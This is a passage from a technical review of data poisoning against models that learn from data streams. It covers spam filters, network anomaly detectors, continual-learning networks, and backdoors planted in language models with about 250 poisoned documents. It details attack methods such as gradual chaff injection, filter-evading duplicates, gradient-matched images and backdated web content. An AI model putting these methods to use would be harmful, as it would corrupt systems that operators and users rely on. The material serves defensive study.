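After T tasks, the original gap between the error and Δ has been multiplied by c_1 × c_2 × … × c_T. Every choice of c_t therefore has one of two problems. The error approaches Δ if this product approaches zero, and otherwise the model never fully loses its starting error, even without an attack.

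Hu and Duan conclude that no method of this type can guarantee convergence when the attacker shifts a fixed fraction of tasks, but their proof assumes that every task is poisoned. If the attacker shifts a random 5% of tasks and the operator detects none of them, the expected error in the same example approaches 0.05Δ. The model still does not converge to the right answer, but the error may be small enough to tolerate. Noise that averages zero is even less harmful, because it prevents convergence only if its variance grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

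When attacks are rare, Hu and Duan propose a check that compares each task with the one before. An unusually large update is hard to interpret on its own, since it could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task correcting a poisoned model. The check therefore combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of the earlier model. In the example above, if c is constant and u_t = w_t − w_{t−1} is the latest update, then

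y_t − y_{t−1} = (u_t − c u_{t−1})/(1 − c).

The operator can thus recover the difference between the last two tasks without knowing whether the earlier model was poisoned. If the difference is much larger than usual, the operator discards both updates, because the check does not identify which task was poisoned. Real models need a matrix version of this formula.

Hu and Duan prove that if K of T tasks are poisoned, the remaining error is at most of order K²/(δT), where δ bounds the probability that the check wrongly flags a clean task. If K stays fixed, the error approaches zero as more tasks arrive. With ten poisoned tasks, for example, K²/T falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 10,000. If K grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, which makes it useless.

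The proof covers only linear regression in which the attacker changes labels and the true relationship stays the same across tasks, so it excludes drift. Its threshold is also very loose, because the check flags a score only when it exceeds √(T/δ) times the typical score on clean data, or about 45 times for T = 100 tasks and δ = 5%. Hu and Duan prove a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

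In their experiments, they instead flagged scores well above the recent average. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten of the tasks at random. The check detected every attack on both sets. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. An attacker who tries to keep the score low would be a harder test.

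### Patient attackers

A patient attacker can exceed a count-based certificate by sending a few examples at a time. The certificate for the handwritten digits covers 509 injected examples, and an attacker who sends two a day passes that limit in about eight and a half months. If the operator deletes old examples, only the injected examples still in the working set count towards the limit, so the attacker has to send new ones fast enough to exceed it despite the deletions.

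Temporal aggregation fails against an attacker who persists long enough. Thirteen months of poisoning can overturn the vote of 24 models that would otherwise agree, and the attack need not be continuous. If the data comes from monthly snapshots of a public website, a few minutes of editing just before each of 13 snapshots could be enough. Longer windows make the attack easier. With n = 12, each poisoned month reaches 12 models, so two poisoned months a year apart could reach all 24.

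The bound of Bose and colleagues covers attacks of any length. However, a burst of injected examples can exceed this bound and Kloft and Laskov's limit, because both assume that the attacker's share of the examples stays constant.

An attacker can evade the task-to-task check by shifting each poisoned task only slightly more than the last, so that the difference between neighbouring tasks stays below the threshold while the total shift grows. After twenty such tasks, the shift could be almost 20 times the largest that would pass the check in a single step. The guarantee still holds if the attacker then stops, but the operator may have to wait through many clean tasks before the error becomes small.

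### Forged dates

Only temporal aggregation uses timestamps, so forged dates do not affect the other three guarantees. For temporal aggregation, the damage depends on whether the operator keeps the old models. An example that arrives today with last year's date cannot change a model that finished training last year. But if the operator rebuilds all 24 models from a dated archive, an attacker who submits examples on a single day could backdate them to 13 different months and win the vote.

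Content can also change after its recorded date, even when that date is genuine. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* shows that an attacker can buy expired domains from such a list and replace the images. In 2023, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used dataset of this type. The list would still show the original collection date, so a new attack would look years old and could enter models for any of those years.

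An operator can avoid this by dating each image from when the operator downloaded it. The dataset's maintainer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users then reject any download whose hash does not match. After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted such checks. The checks also reject images that a website has only resized or compressed, so users lose some clean data.

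## Experiments on screening, delaying and removing examples

Operators can supplement the content-blind retention rules with tests of whether an example belongs in the working set. Some tests run at admission, and others run while examples wait for training or after a model has failed. Most of the experiments below date from 2008 to 2019 and used small models.

### Four tests

The simplest screening method is the distance test from Kloft and Laskov's detector, with a separate centre for each class, calculated as the average of that class's trusted examples. It catches crude outliers, but a mislabelled example can pass if it lies where two classes overlap.

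A loss test relies on the current model instead. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González skipped an arriving example if the classifier gave its label a probability below a threshold β. With β = 0.1, they would reject a message labelled as spam if the filter gave it a 5% chance of being spam. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 10% of the training stream designed to make it confuse 6 and 9. The attack raised the error between those two digits from 12% to 25%. The loss test removed the whole effect and did no harm when there was no attack. However, the digits did not drift over time, and the attacker did not design the poison to pass the test.

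Laishram and Phoha's filter compares an example's label with those of its neighbours. It clusters the waiting examples by content alone, then adds the label as an extra coordinate, multiplied by a weight ω. Each example's score is its average squared distance from the others in its cluster, and the filter removes examples with unusually high scores. Suppose a cluster contains 95 legitimate messages with the correct label and five injected copies labelled as spam. The label coordinate adds 0.05ω² to the score of each legitimate message and 0.95ω² to the score of each injected one. If the attacker supplies 60 of the 100 messages, it adds 0.6ω² and 0.4ω² respectively, so the filter is more likely to remove the legitimate messages than the injected ones.

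Rejection on negative impact (RONI) directly measures how much a new example harms a model. The operator trains one model without the example and another with it, then compares their errors on trusted data. If the example clearly increases the errors, the operator leaves it out. Nelson and colleagues proposed this test after their attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter.

### Rejection on negative impact in SpamBayes

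SpamBayes scores each word from 0 to 1 by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. (A further adjustment, ignored here, pulls the scores of rare words towards a default.) Suppose the training set contains 5,000 messages of each kind. A word that appears in ten legitimate messages and one spam message has a score of 0.09. If 101 messages, each containing a whole dictionary, are then added as spam, the word appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.91. The score of a word 100 times as common in both kinds of mail would rise only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack works with so few messages because it changes the scores of thousands of rare words at once.

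The most damaging dictionary that an attacker could realistically compile contained 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. When attack messages containing these words made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

To test RONI, Nelson and colleagues drew five samples from the existing mail, each with 20 training messages and 50 validation messages. They trained on each set of 20 with and without the message being tested. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures therefore caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam.

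The tiny training sets probably explain much of this success, because one message among 21 has a large effect, while one among 10,000 has almost none. But the sets came from the operator's own mail, which may already contain poison. If 1% of that mail is injected, a random set of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one injected message, which would damage the model used as the baseline for comparison. An attacker could also put fewer words in each message to keep its effect below the threshold, but would then have to send more messages.

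RONI failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one future message. The attacker guesses some of the message's words and sends them in spam. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. RONI could not measure this harm because the target had not yet arrived and so was not in the validation set.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the score thresholds after each training run. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during dictionary attacks, but even when just 1% of the training data was poisoned, almost all spam ended up in the "unsure" category.

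### When a filter stops fast poisoning

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analysed four defences for a linear classifier that updates after every example. An example with a positive label moves the classifier's weights towards the example's features, and one with a negative label moves them away. The attacker picks target weights and sends examples that push the current weights straight towards them. The attacker knows which examples the defence filters out and sends only ones that pass.

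| Defence | What the filter admits | Fast poisoning is possible if | Poisoning cannot reach the target if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Any example whose features have limited total size | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Examples of limited size, with labels from the operator's annotator | The admitted examples include arbitrarily small pushes straight towards the target | All admitted pushes lie in a convex region that excludes the target's direction |
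| Distance to centre | Examples near the centre of their class | The accepted region of either class includes the zero point | The regions are small and both centres push away from the target |
| Slab | Examples near their class centre along the line that joins the two centres | The accepted region of either class includes the zero point | Neither region includes it, and the target requires a push against the direction of that line |

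A norm limit fails because it lets the attacker push in any direction. The number of examples the attacker needs grows only logarithmically with the precision. If the bound is 100 examples for getting within 1% of the original distance, it is 200 for getting within 0.01%.

The slab defence filters examples by their position along the line between the two class centres. Suppose the centres are at +1 and −1, and the filter admits examples within 0.8 of their own centre. Every admitted positive example lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and every negative one between −1.8 and −0.2. All of these examples increase the weight on this direction, so no number of them can reverse its sign. If the filter instead admits examples within 1.2 of their centre, the attacker can send positive examples at −0.1, each of which reduces the weight. The slab protects only this direction, so an attacker who wants one unusual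 message misclassified may be able to change other weights instead.

When a labelling oracle assigns the labels, the attacker chooses only the content of the examples. If a linear rule separates the classes perfectly and the oracle always follows it, every example pushes the weights partly towards that rule, so the attacker cannot reverse the classifier. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence because they had no suitable labelling functions for their data.

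They tested the other three on four datasets, using attacks that aimed for the exact reverse of the clean model. The slab defence resisted best, staying in the range where the theory rules out a successful attack even when it admitted 70% to 80% of clean examples. The observed boundaries did not always match the predicted ones, partly because a strict filter also increases the number of examples an attack needs.

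### Why easy problems are harder to poison

An attacker may want the classifier to make errors throughout the stream, not just at the end. Clean examples repair the damage between attacks, so the attacker's success depends on how fast the classifier learns from them. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme cases. In both, the attacker sends one example for every ten clean ones, and the only defence is a norm limit.

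In the easy problem, each example is a single number, either 1 or −1, and its sign is its label. One clean example contains all the information needed to classify the others. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, or one error per injected example.

The hard problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. By a rough calculation, injected examples can lower each weight by more than clean examples raise it. Each feature appears once in every 10,000 clean examples on average, and 1,000 injected examples arrive in that time. Each injected example can include every feature and lower each weight by up to 0.01, so together they can lower each weight by up to 10. The one clean example containing the feature raises its weight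 by at most 1.

The experiments showed the same pattern on real data with 10% poison. Errors were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100. Images with 784 features fell in between, so the number of features alone does not determine the difficulty. This was perhaps because all the images had a similar layout. When defences were weak, the attacker could cause more errors on the film reviews than the number of examples it injected. A spam filter with a large vocabulary of rare words is probably more like the film reviews than the breast cancer data.

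### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Most filters look for examples that stand out, so an attacker can try to send examples that do not. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* and analyzed how few distinct examples they need. According to Wang and colleagues, these attacks broke several filters in the offline setting, where the learner has all the data at once and finds the model that fits it best.

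An attacker can defeat tests for isolated points by repeating a few examples. Thirty identical injected messages lie at distance zero from one another, while a genuine message on an unusual subject may have no close neighbour. A filter that removes the most isolated messages would remove that genuine message before the copies. Copies can also pass a test that flags examples with high loss if the operator runs it after training, because a model that has fitted 30 copies may assign them a low loss.

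When Wang and colleagues adapted one of these attacks to their online classifier, it was ineffective because it ignored the order of the examples. The attacks are still relevant to streams when an operator collects a working set and trains a new model every night. Each night's training is offline, so the original results are closer to that case.

Attackers can also exploit the order in which examples arrive. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) compared several ways of choosing which positions in a stream to alter. One method altered a block of early examples to produce a wrong classifier, then altered others at regular intervals to reinforce it. Attacks that used the order did much more damage than those that ignored it. Classifiers whose learning rate (the size of each update) fell quickly were more vulnerable, probably because a few examples then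 determined most of the result.

Paracha (2026) tested SecureLearn, which combines a data filter with adversarial training (training on deliberately difficult inputs). In tests limited to three poisoning attacks, it kept accuracy above 90% for four types of model, and recall above 75%. Recall is the share of items in a class that the model finds, so a model could reach both figures and still miss nearly a quarter of the items in a class.

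### Gradual poisoning and ANTIDOTE

If a filter learns from the examples it admits, an attacker can shift it a little at a time. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem in a detector that monitors traffic between the sites of a large network. The attacker wants to send a denial-of-service flood, which overwhelms a victim with traffic, along one route without raising an alarm.

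The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Four directions capture most of the normal variation in traffic across the network, and the detector raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them. Each week, the operator removes the measurements that raised alarms and trains a new detector on the rest, so each detector filters the training data for the next.

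Before the flood, the attacker adds variance to the chosen route by sending extra traffic, called chaff, in amounts that change over time. PCA follows variance, so one of its four directions turns towards the route, and the later flood looks like normal variation. An attacker who can see the current traffic does best by adding chaff when traffic is already high.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested injection attacks on measurements from Abilene, a network with 12 sites. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of chaff (traffic added by the attacker) that increased traffic on the affected links by 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%.

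Sudden poisoning also worked, but gradual poisoning can achieve as much with far less chaff, because each week's chaff only has to pass a detector that the previous week's chaff has already shifted. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) compared rates of increase. Increasing the chaff by 5% or 15% a week had a large effect within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks but were harder to notice.

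ANTIDOTE replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the measurements from their median. For example, the measurements −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Adding a value of 100 raises the variance to about 1,390 but the median absolute deviation only to 1.5. A few extreme measurements therefore have little influence on the directions the detector learns. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently, because the old formula would have raised too many false alarms with the new directions.

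On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally. With 10% chaff, the PCA detector became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. ANTIDOTE reduces the influence of suspicious data without having to identify it, as an admission filter must. This protection isn't guaranteed, because a median resists contamination only in a minority of the measurements, and an attacker who controls a router can send chaff for as much of the week as they like.

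### What filters do to clean data

A filter that rejects clean examples can increase the attacker's share of the working set. Suppose 10% of arrivals are injected and all the injected examples pass, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If the filter admits 90% of clean examples, the injected share of the admitted data is 11%. It rises to 14% if the filter admits 70%, and to 27% if it admits 30%.

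Wang and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off by setting each filter to admit 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of clean examples. Errors were usually lowest at 70% or 90%, which meant discarding 30% or 10% of the clean data. Stricter filters slowed learning more than they slowed the attack, while looser ones allowed fast poisoning.

Filters reject some kinds of clean examples more often than others. Suppose a filter admits 90% of clean mail but only 40% of the messages in a minority language that makes up 2% of that mail. These messages then make up 0.9% of the admitted clean mail, less than half their original share. Losing them would barely change average accuracy.

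Under drift, a loss test can reject the examples that would help a filter adapt. When a recipient drags a new kind of advertisement to the junk folder, the message is useful for training because the current filter got it wrong. If the filter gives it a 3% chance of being spam, a loss test with β = 0.1 rejects it. The filter then learns nothing from the correction, so the test is likely to reject the next one as well. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold reduces adaptation to drift.

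Drift detectors have the opposite weakness, because they look for new kinds of data to include in training, and poison can look new too. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tried to distinguish poison from genuinely new data by adding random noise to each input and measuring how much the model's output changed. Noise can damage a backdoor's trigger and reverse the model's decision, whereas the output for a genuinely new input should change less. Preliminary tests on network traffic and Android malware gave strong signals, and methods designed only for drift or only for poison could not handle both.

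The experiments used a model that already contained the backdoor. The test may therefore be less useful against the first injected examples, because a model that has not yet learned the trigger does not respond unusually to it. The noise must also be strong enough to disable the trigger without changing the output for clean inputs.

### Trusted data and delay

Wang and colleagues calculated their class centres from a clean set that the attacker could not alter. Fixed centres prevent the gradual attack on Kloft and Laskov's detector, but they become outdated as clean data drifts. An operator who refreshes the trusted set has to check the new examples by some other means, such as manual review.

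Collinge and colleagues took a weighted average of the predictions of two models, one of which learned 1,000 times as fast as the other. The operator adjusted the weights according to how well the models performed on a trusted set of 200 clean examples. The fast model had 92% of the weight before the attack. Its weight fell to 8% while the attacker was supplying 17% of the training points, and recovered afterwards. Shifting weight to the slow model limited the damage without screening out any injected examples.

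The size of the trusted set determines which kinds of harm it can reveal. A group that makes up 1% of clean mail would have two examples on average in a random set of 200, and a 13% chance of having none. An outdated trusted set would also favour the slow model after a genuine change in the data.

Quarantine holds new examples back before training. Kloft and Laskov suggested a hold of 24 hours, for instance. The delay gives users time to correct labels and lets the operator examine a batch as a whole, which makes a burst of 200 similar messages easier to recognise. Quarantine also slows gradual attacks. If an attacker waits for each batch of poison to enter the model before sending a more extreme one, adding a one-week hold to weekly retraining turns a three-week attack into one of about six weeks. However, the model also learns about new spam a week later, and if nobody checks the waiting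 examples, they enter the training set unchanged after the hold.

### Rollback, tracing and unlearning

Rollback restores a model saved before the attack. The operator also has to restore the working set, or the next model will be trained on the injected examples again. Deleting those examples doesn't bring back the clean ones they displaced, about 181 in the burst of 200 under random-out, which the operator can recover only from an archive. The starting date of the attack is often uncertain, so the operator may roll back too little and keep some poison, or too far and discard legitimate drift.

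An operator can use a known failure to find the injected examples. For example, if a focused attack blocks a customer's bid and the customer complains, the operator can add the bid to RONI's validation set, which lacked it when the attack messages arrived, and rerun the test on the stored spam.

Removing one message at a time from the full training set would probably not reveal the attack. In a mailbox with 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate messages, a word that appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones has a spam score of 0.09. A hundred attack messages raise the score to 0.91. Removing any one of them changes the score by less than 0.001, although removing all 100 restores it to 0.09. RONI's tiny training sets would help, because each suspect message would be the only attack message in most of them.

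Wang and Chaudhuri study a classifier that learns by small updates. They work backwards through the updates to calculate how each example affects later errors, and use this to find the most damaging changes an attacker could make. An operator with a complete log of the stream could use the same calculation to rank examples by how much they contributed to a failure.

Unlearning removes an example's effect from a model that has already trained on it. In a filter that only counts words, unlearning is exact and takes little compute, because the operator can subtract the message's words from the counts. The operator needs the original message to do this.

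In a classifier that learns by small updates, an early example affects the size and direction of every later update, so the operator can't remove its effect by subtracting a fixed amount. To remove it exactly, the operator has to restore a version saved before the example arrived and repeat the later training without it. For a message learned 90 days ago, that means repeating 90 days of updates. If a loss test screened the arrivals, it may accept examples under the repaired model that it rejected under the poisoned one, so the operator also needs to have kept the rejected examples.

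Levine and Feizi's partition method reduces the computation needed for exact removal, because each example is in only one model's training set. With 250 models, deleting one example means retraining one model on 0.4% of the data. Deleting 200 examples scattered across the training sets could mean retraining more than half of the models.

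## Experiments on neural networks trained from a stream

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning methods try to prevent it. Many of these methods use a replay memory, a small store of old examples that the operator mixes into each new round of training. The memory is a working set with a retention rule, often reservoir sampling. But the network also trains on all the new data and keeps its weights between rounds.

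In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network forgets when it is trained in stages, and how much keeping some earlier records helps. The network learned to recognise normal traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages of two classes each. Without any earlier records, its final accuracy was 0.52%, the share of test records that belonged to the last two classes. Keeping 1% of the earlier records raised accuracy to 99.49%, and keeping 10% raised it to 99.94%. Training on all the data at once gave 99.97%.

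### How often the network trains on a stored example

A poisoned example in the memory affects every later update that uses it. At each stage, the detector made up to 100 passes over the new records and the memory together, so it could train on a first-stage record up to 100 times while it was new, and up to 300 more times if it stayed in the memory for the other three stages.

In a continuous stream, how often the network repeats an example depends on the retention rule. Suppose the network trains on each arrival once and also on one example drawn at random from a memory of k examples. If each arrival replaces either the oldest example in memory or a random one, an example stays for k arrivals on average and has a 1/k chance of being drawn at each. The network therefore replays it once on average, whatever the size of the memory.

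In a reservoir, the i-th arrival is in the memory at a later time j with probability k/j. The network then draws it with probability 1/k, so the expected number of replays by time t is

1/(i + 1) + 1/(i + 2) + … + 1/t ≈ ln(t/i).

By the 100,000th arrival, the network has replayed the 1,000th arrival 4.6 times on average and the 90,000th only 0.1 times. At any moment, every arrival so far is equally likely to be in the reservoir, but the network replays early arrivals more in total. These averages include examples that never entered the reservoir. With k = 1,000, the 10,000th arrival has a one-in-ten chance of entering, and if it does, the network replays it about 23 times by the 100,000th arrival. An attacker who gets a few examples into the reservoir early can therefore influence many updates.

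### Rewriting the memory

Ariffin and colleagues attacked the memory directly. Their attacker could rewrite stored records but could not see or change the network's weights. Such an attacker has to break into the system that stores the records or the one that labels them, which is much harder than sending traffic to the detector.

One attack gave a random wrong label to every record in the network's memory. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the memory held only 1% of the earlier records. The memory was the network's only source of examples from earlier classes, so the network had no correctly labelled examples of those classes left.

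The poisoned network probably learned the two newest classes correctly and learned the false labels for everything else. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that it could not learn even the current classes and assigned almost everything to a single class. But its macro-F1, an average that counts rare and common classes equally, was 0.21, while the network without a memory, which did put almost everything in one class, scored 0.001.

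In the other attack, Ariffin and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing the packet timings in some stored records and labelling those records as normal traffic. A real intruder could produce the same trigger by spacing out packets. With the 1% memory, overall accuracy stayed at 99.92%. They ran three tests of the backdoor at each of three memory sizes (1%, 5% and 10%). In six of the nine tests, an estimated 95% to 100% of triggered attacks passed as normal. The other three gave impossible values of 150% to 220%. The estimate divides the extra errors by the number of newly altered records, and it is unreliable when that number is small or when triggers from an earlier round remain in the test data. The experiments also used only one dataset and one random seed, so the exact success rates deserve little weight.

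The backdoor was less well hidden with the 10% memory. Accuracy fell to 97.76%, which Ariffin and colleagues describe as almost unnoticeable. But an operator who tracked errors would probably notice, because the error rate rose about 45-fold, from 0.05% to 2.24%.

In both attack experiments, normal traffic appeared only in the first stage, whereas on a live network it arrives all the time. When Ariffin and colleagues included it in every stage of a test without an attack, even the neural network without a memory finished with 77% accuracy. Correctly labelled normal traffic in the later stages would probably also have limited the damage from the false labels, at least for the normal class.

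### Making a network forget through new data

An attacker who cannot alter the memory can still use new examples to damage what the network learned earlier. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained networks on five image tasks and tried to make them forget the first by poisoning 1% to 5% of the training data for the last two. Their simplest attack inserted images from the first task with false labels.

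PACOL itself uses correct labels. It relies on gradients, which give the direction in which an example pushes the network's weights. The attacker slightly alters images from the current task so that their gradient comes as close as possible to that of mislabelled images from the old task:

minimise the distance between g(altered new images, true labels) and g(old images, false labels).

Training on the altered images then changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the mislabelled ones. The attacker repeats the calculation for several states of the network, so that the images keep working as the weights change. No pixel changes by more than about 6% of the brightness range in the tests described here, and a person would probably miss the difference.

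The networks in these tests used generative replay, in which a second network generates imitations of old examples, which are used instead of stored real ones. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five. The PACOL figures are for an attacker who did not know the network's weights or architecture but had similar data from the first task and trained a substitute network on it.

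| Images | No attack | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 5% | False labels, 1% | False labels, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | 93.3% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
| Handwritten digits, two per task | 87.1% | 72.5% | 63.7% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| House numbers, two digits per task | 71.0% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 35.5% | 14.7% |

On the house numbers, the attacker with a substitute network did slightly more damage at every poison level than the fully informed attacker, who knew the network's weights, although Liu and Ditzler report that the fully informed attacker did the most damage. PACOL had little effect on small colour photographs, where even a fully informed attacker with 5% poison lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 75.6%.

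False labels do far more damage than PACOL, but they are easier to filter out. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the data in a task of telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, then removed the 5% of images furthest from the centre of their class. This removed 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the PACOL images, where random removal would catch 5%. Another outlier detector, a one-class support vector machine, removed 58% of the PACOL images from the colour photographs when it used features learned by a network. PACOL is therefore hard to detect with some filters but not all, and it was not designed to evade the support vector machine.

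Earlier experiments on continual learning used backdoors to similar effect. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) points out that an attacker can spread the poison over time and start at any point in the stream. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports damage from 1% poison with triggers that people cannot see. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), an attack on a network with generative replay lowered accuracy on the first pair of handwritten digits from 84% to 43%. Accuracy on the next three pairs fell by at most two points.

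### Preparing a network for a final batch

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-Time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced accumulative poisoning, which exploits the order of updates. The attacker first sends batches that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the network very sensitive to a later trigger batch. Here "trigger" means a batch of training data, not a pattern in an input.

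A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss (a measure of error) on clean data and g_trigger the gradient on the final batch. An update of size η on that batch changes the clean loss by approximately

−η × (g_clean · g_trigger).

In ordinary training, the two gradients point in roughly similar directions, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker uses the preparatory batches to make the dot product strongly negative while keeping the current loss low. An operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing wrong until the last update.

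If the operator then restores the model saved just before the trigger batch, that model is still vulnerable to another trigger batch. Retraining from scratch on the working set in random order breaks the sequence, although the preparatory examples may still do some harm as ordinary poison.

### One poisoned task

The attacks above require some knowledge of the old tasks or the current network, but the single-task attacker that Pawlak and colleagues studied knows neither. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, they blurred all the training images of one class in the third task. The network had no memory and used a method that keeps its outputs close to those of its previous version.

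Final accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on the two later tasks from 63.9% to 50.2%. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all ten classes together, the same blurred images did not reduce accuracy on the other tasks. Blurring only half the classes in a task often did more damage than blurring all of them. They suggest that the network learns to use blur to tell the classes apart and that this false cue interferes with later learning.

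The attack works well only if the attacker controls almost all the images in the chosen classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of those images was much less effective than blurring all of them. The attack is a realistic threat if one supplier provides the whole batch, but not if an attacker contributes a few per cent of each class.

When Pawlak and colleagues strengthened the protection of old knowledge tenfold, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1 percentage points, while the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4.

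A replay memory of 2,000 images confined the damage to the poisoned task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks was 73.8% with the attack and 73.9% without it, and accuracy on later tasks did not fall. But the attacker could poison only one task, so everything in the memory was clean when that task arrived. An attacker who had been active for longer would already have examples in the memory.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the network before it trains on each task and checking it afterwards. The check compares the average activity of each layer before and after training, and measures how quickly the differences add up across the layers. The differences add up faster for a poisoned task. If the rate exceeds a threshold taken from an early task assumed to be clean, the operator restores the saved weights and skips the new task.

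With the simplest threshold, the check caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. (The paper says its test set was 92% clean, but the overall accuracies fit a figure of about 69%.) False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one task in 100 is poisoned by blurring half the classes, nearly four in five of the tasks the operator skips will be clean, and the network will not learn the new classes they contain.

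### The number or the fraction of poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a language model on more clean data dilutes the effect of poisoned examples. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones among them received much more clean data. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then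 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 250 documents, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the generated text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger. The researchers counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

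Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched an existing model from English to German. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when many came in the same batch. They suspect that the number of successive updates containing poison also matters. If so, a replay memory helps the attacker, because it spreads the same few examples over many updates.

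In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on example answers) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. However, the training data always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals to harmful requests without the trigger. The experiment shows that unrelated data weakens the backdoor very little, but does not test a large increase in refusals alone.

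The word-count filter described earlier helps to explain why dilution fails against a backdoor. Suppose an attacker invents a word and sends it only in messages labelled as legitimate. Its spam score is 0 however much clean mail the operator adds, because no clean message contains it. (As before, this ignores the adjustment for rare words.)

Dilution works much better against a dictionary attack, because the attack uses words that also occur in clean mail. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised a word's spam score from 0.09 to 0.91 in a set of 10,000 clean messages. With 100,000 clean messages in the same proportions, they would raise it only to 0.53. Souly and colleagues' result therefore applies to triggers absent from clean data, and probably not to attacks on overall accuracy.

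For a backdoor, the number of injected examples in the working set matters as well as the attacker's share. If the attacker supplies 1% of arrivals, a uniform sample of 10,000 contains about 100 injected examples, and one of 100,000 contains about 1,000. A larger set could therefore make a backdoor easier to plant, although it slows the attack on Kloft and Laskov's detector. Sampling can reduce the number of injected examples. If 250 injected documents arrive and the operator keeps a random 40% of the stream, about 100 remain, but an attacker who knows this can send 625 so that about 250 remain.

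The threshold of 250 documents is not a general constant. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Training repeatedly on a small set could make each injected document count more than once.

### How long poison stays in the weights

Retraining from scratch on a cleaned working set removes the direct effect of the deleted examples if the starting weights are clean. Under incremental updating, the effect stays in the weights, so recovery depends on how fast later training erases it.

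Souly and colleagues measured this for the language-switching backdoor. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original 143,000-batch training run, then on clean data for about 1,000 batches. The backdoor's success rate declined roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. The model also became less likely to respond to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident.

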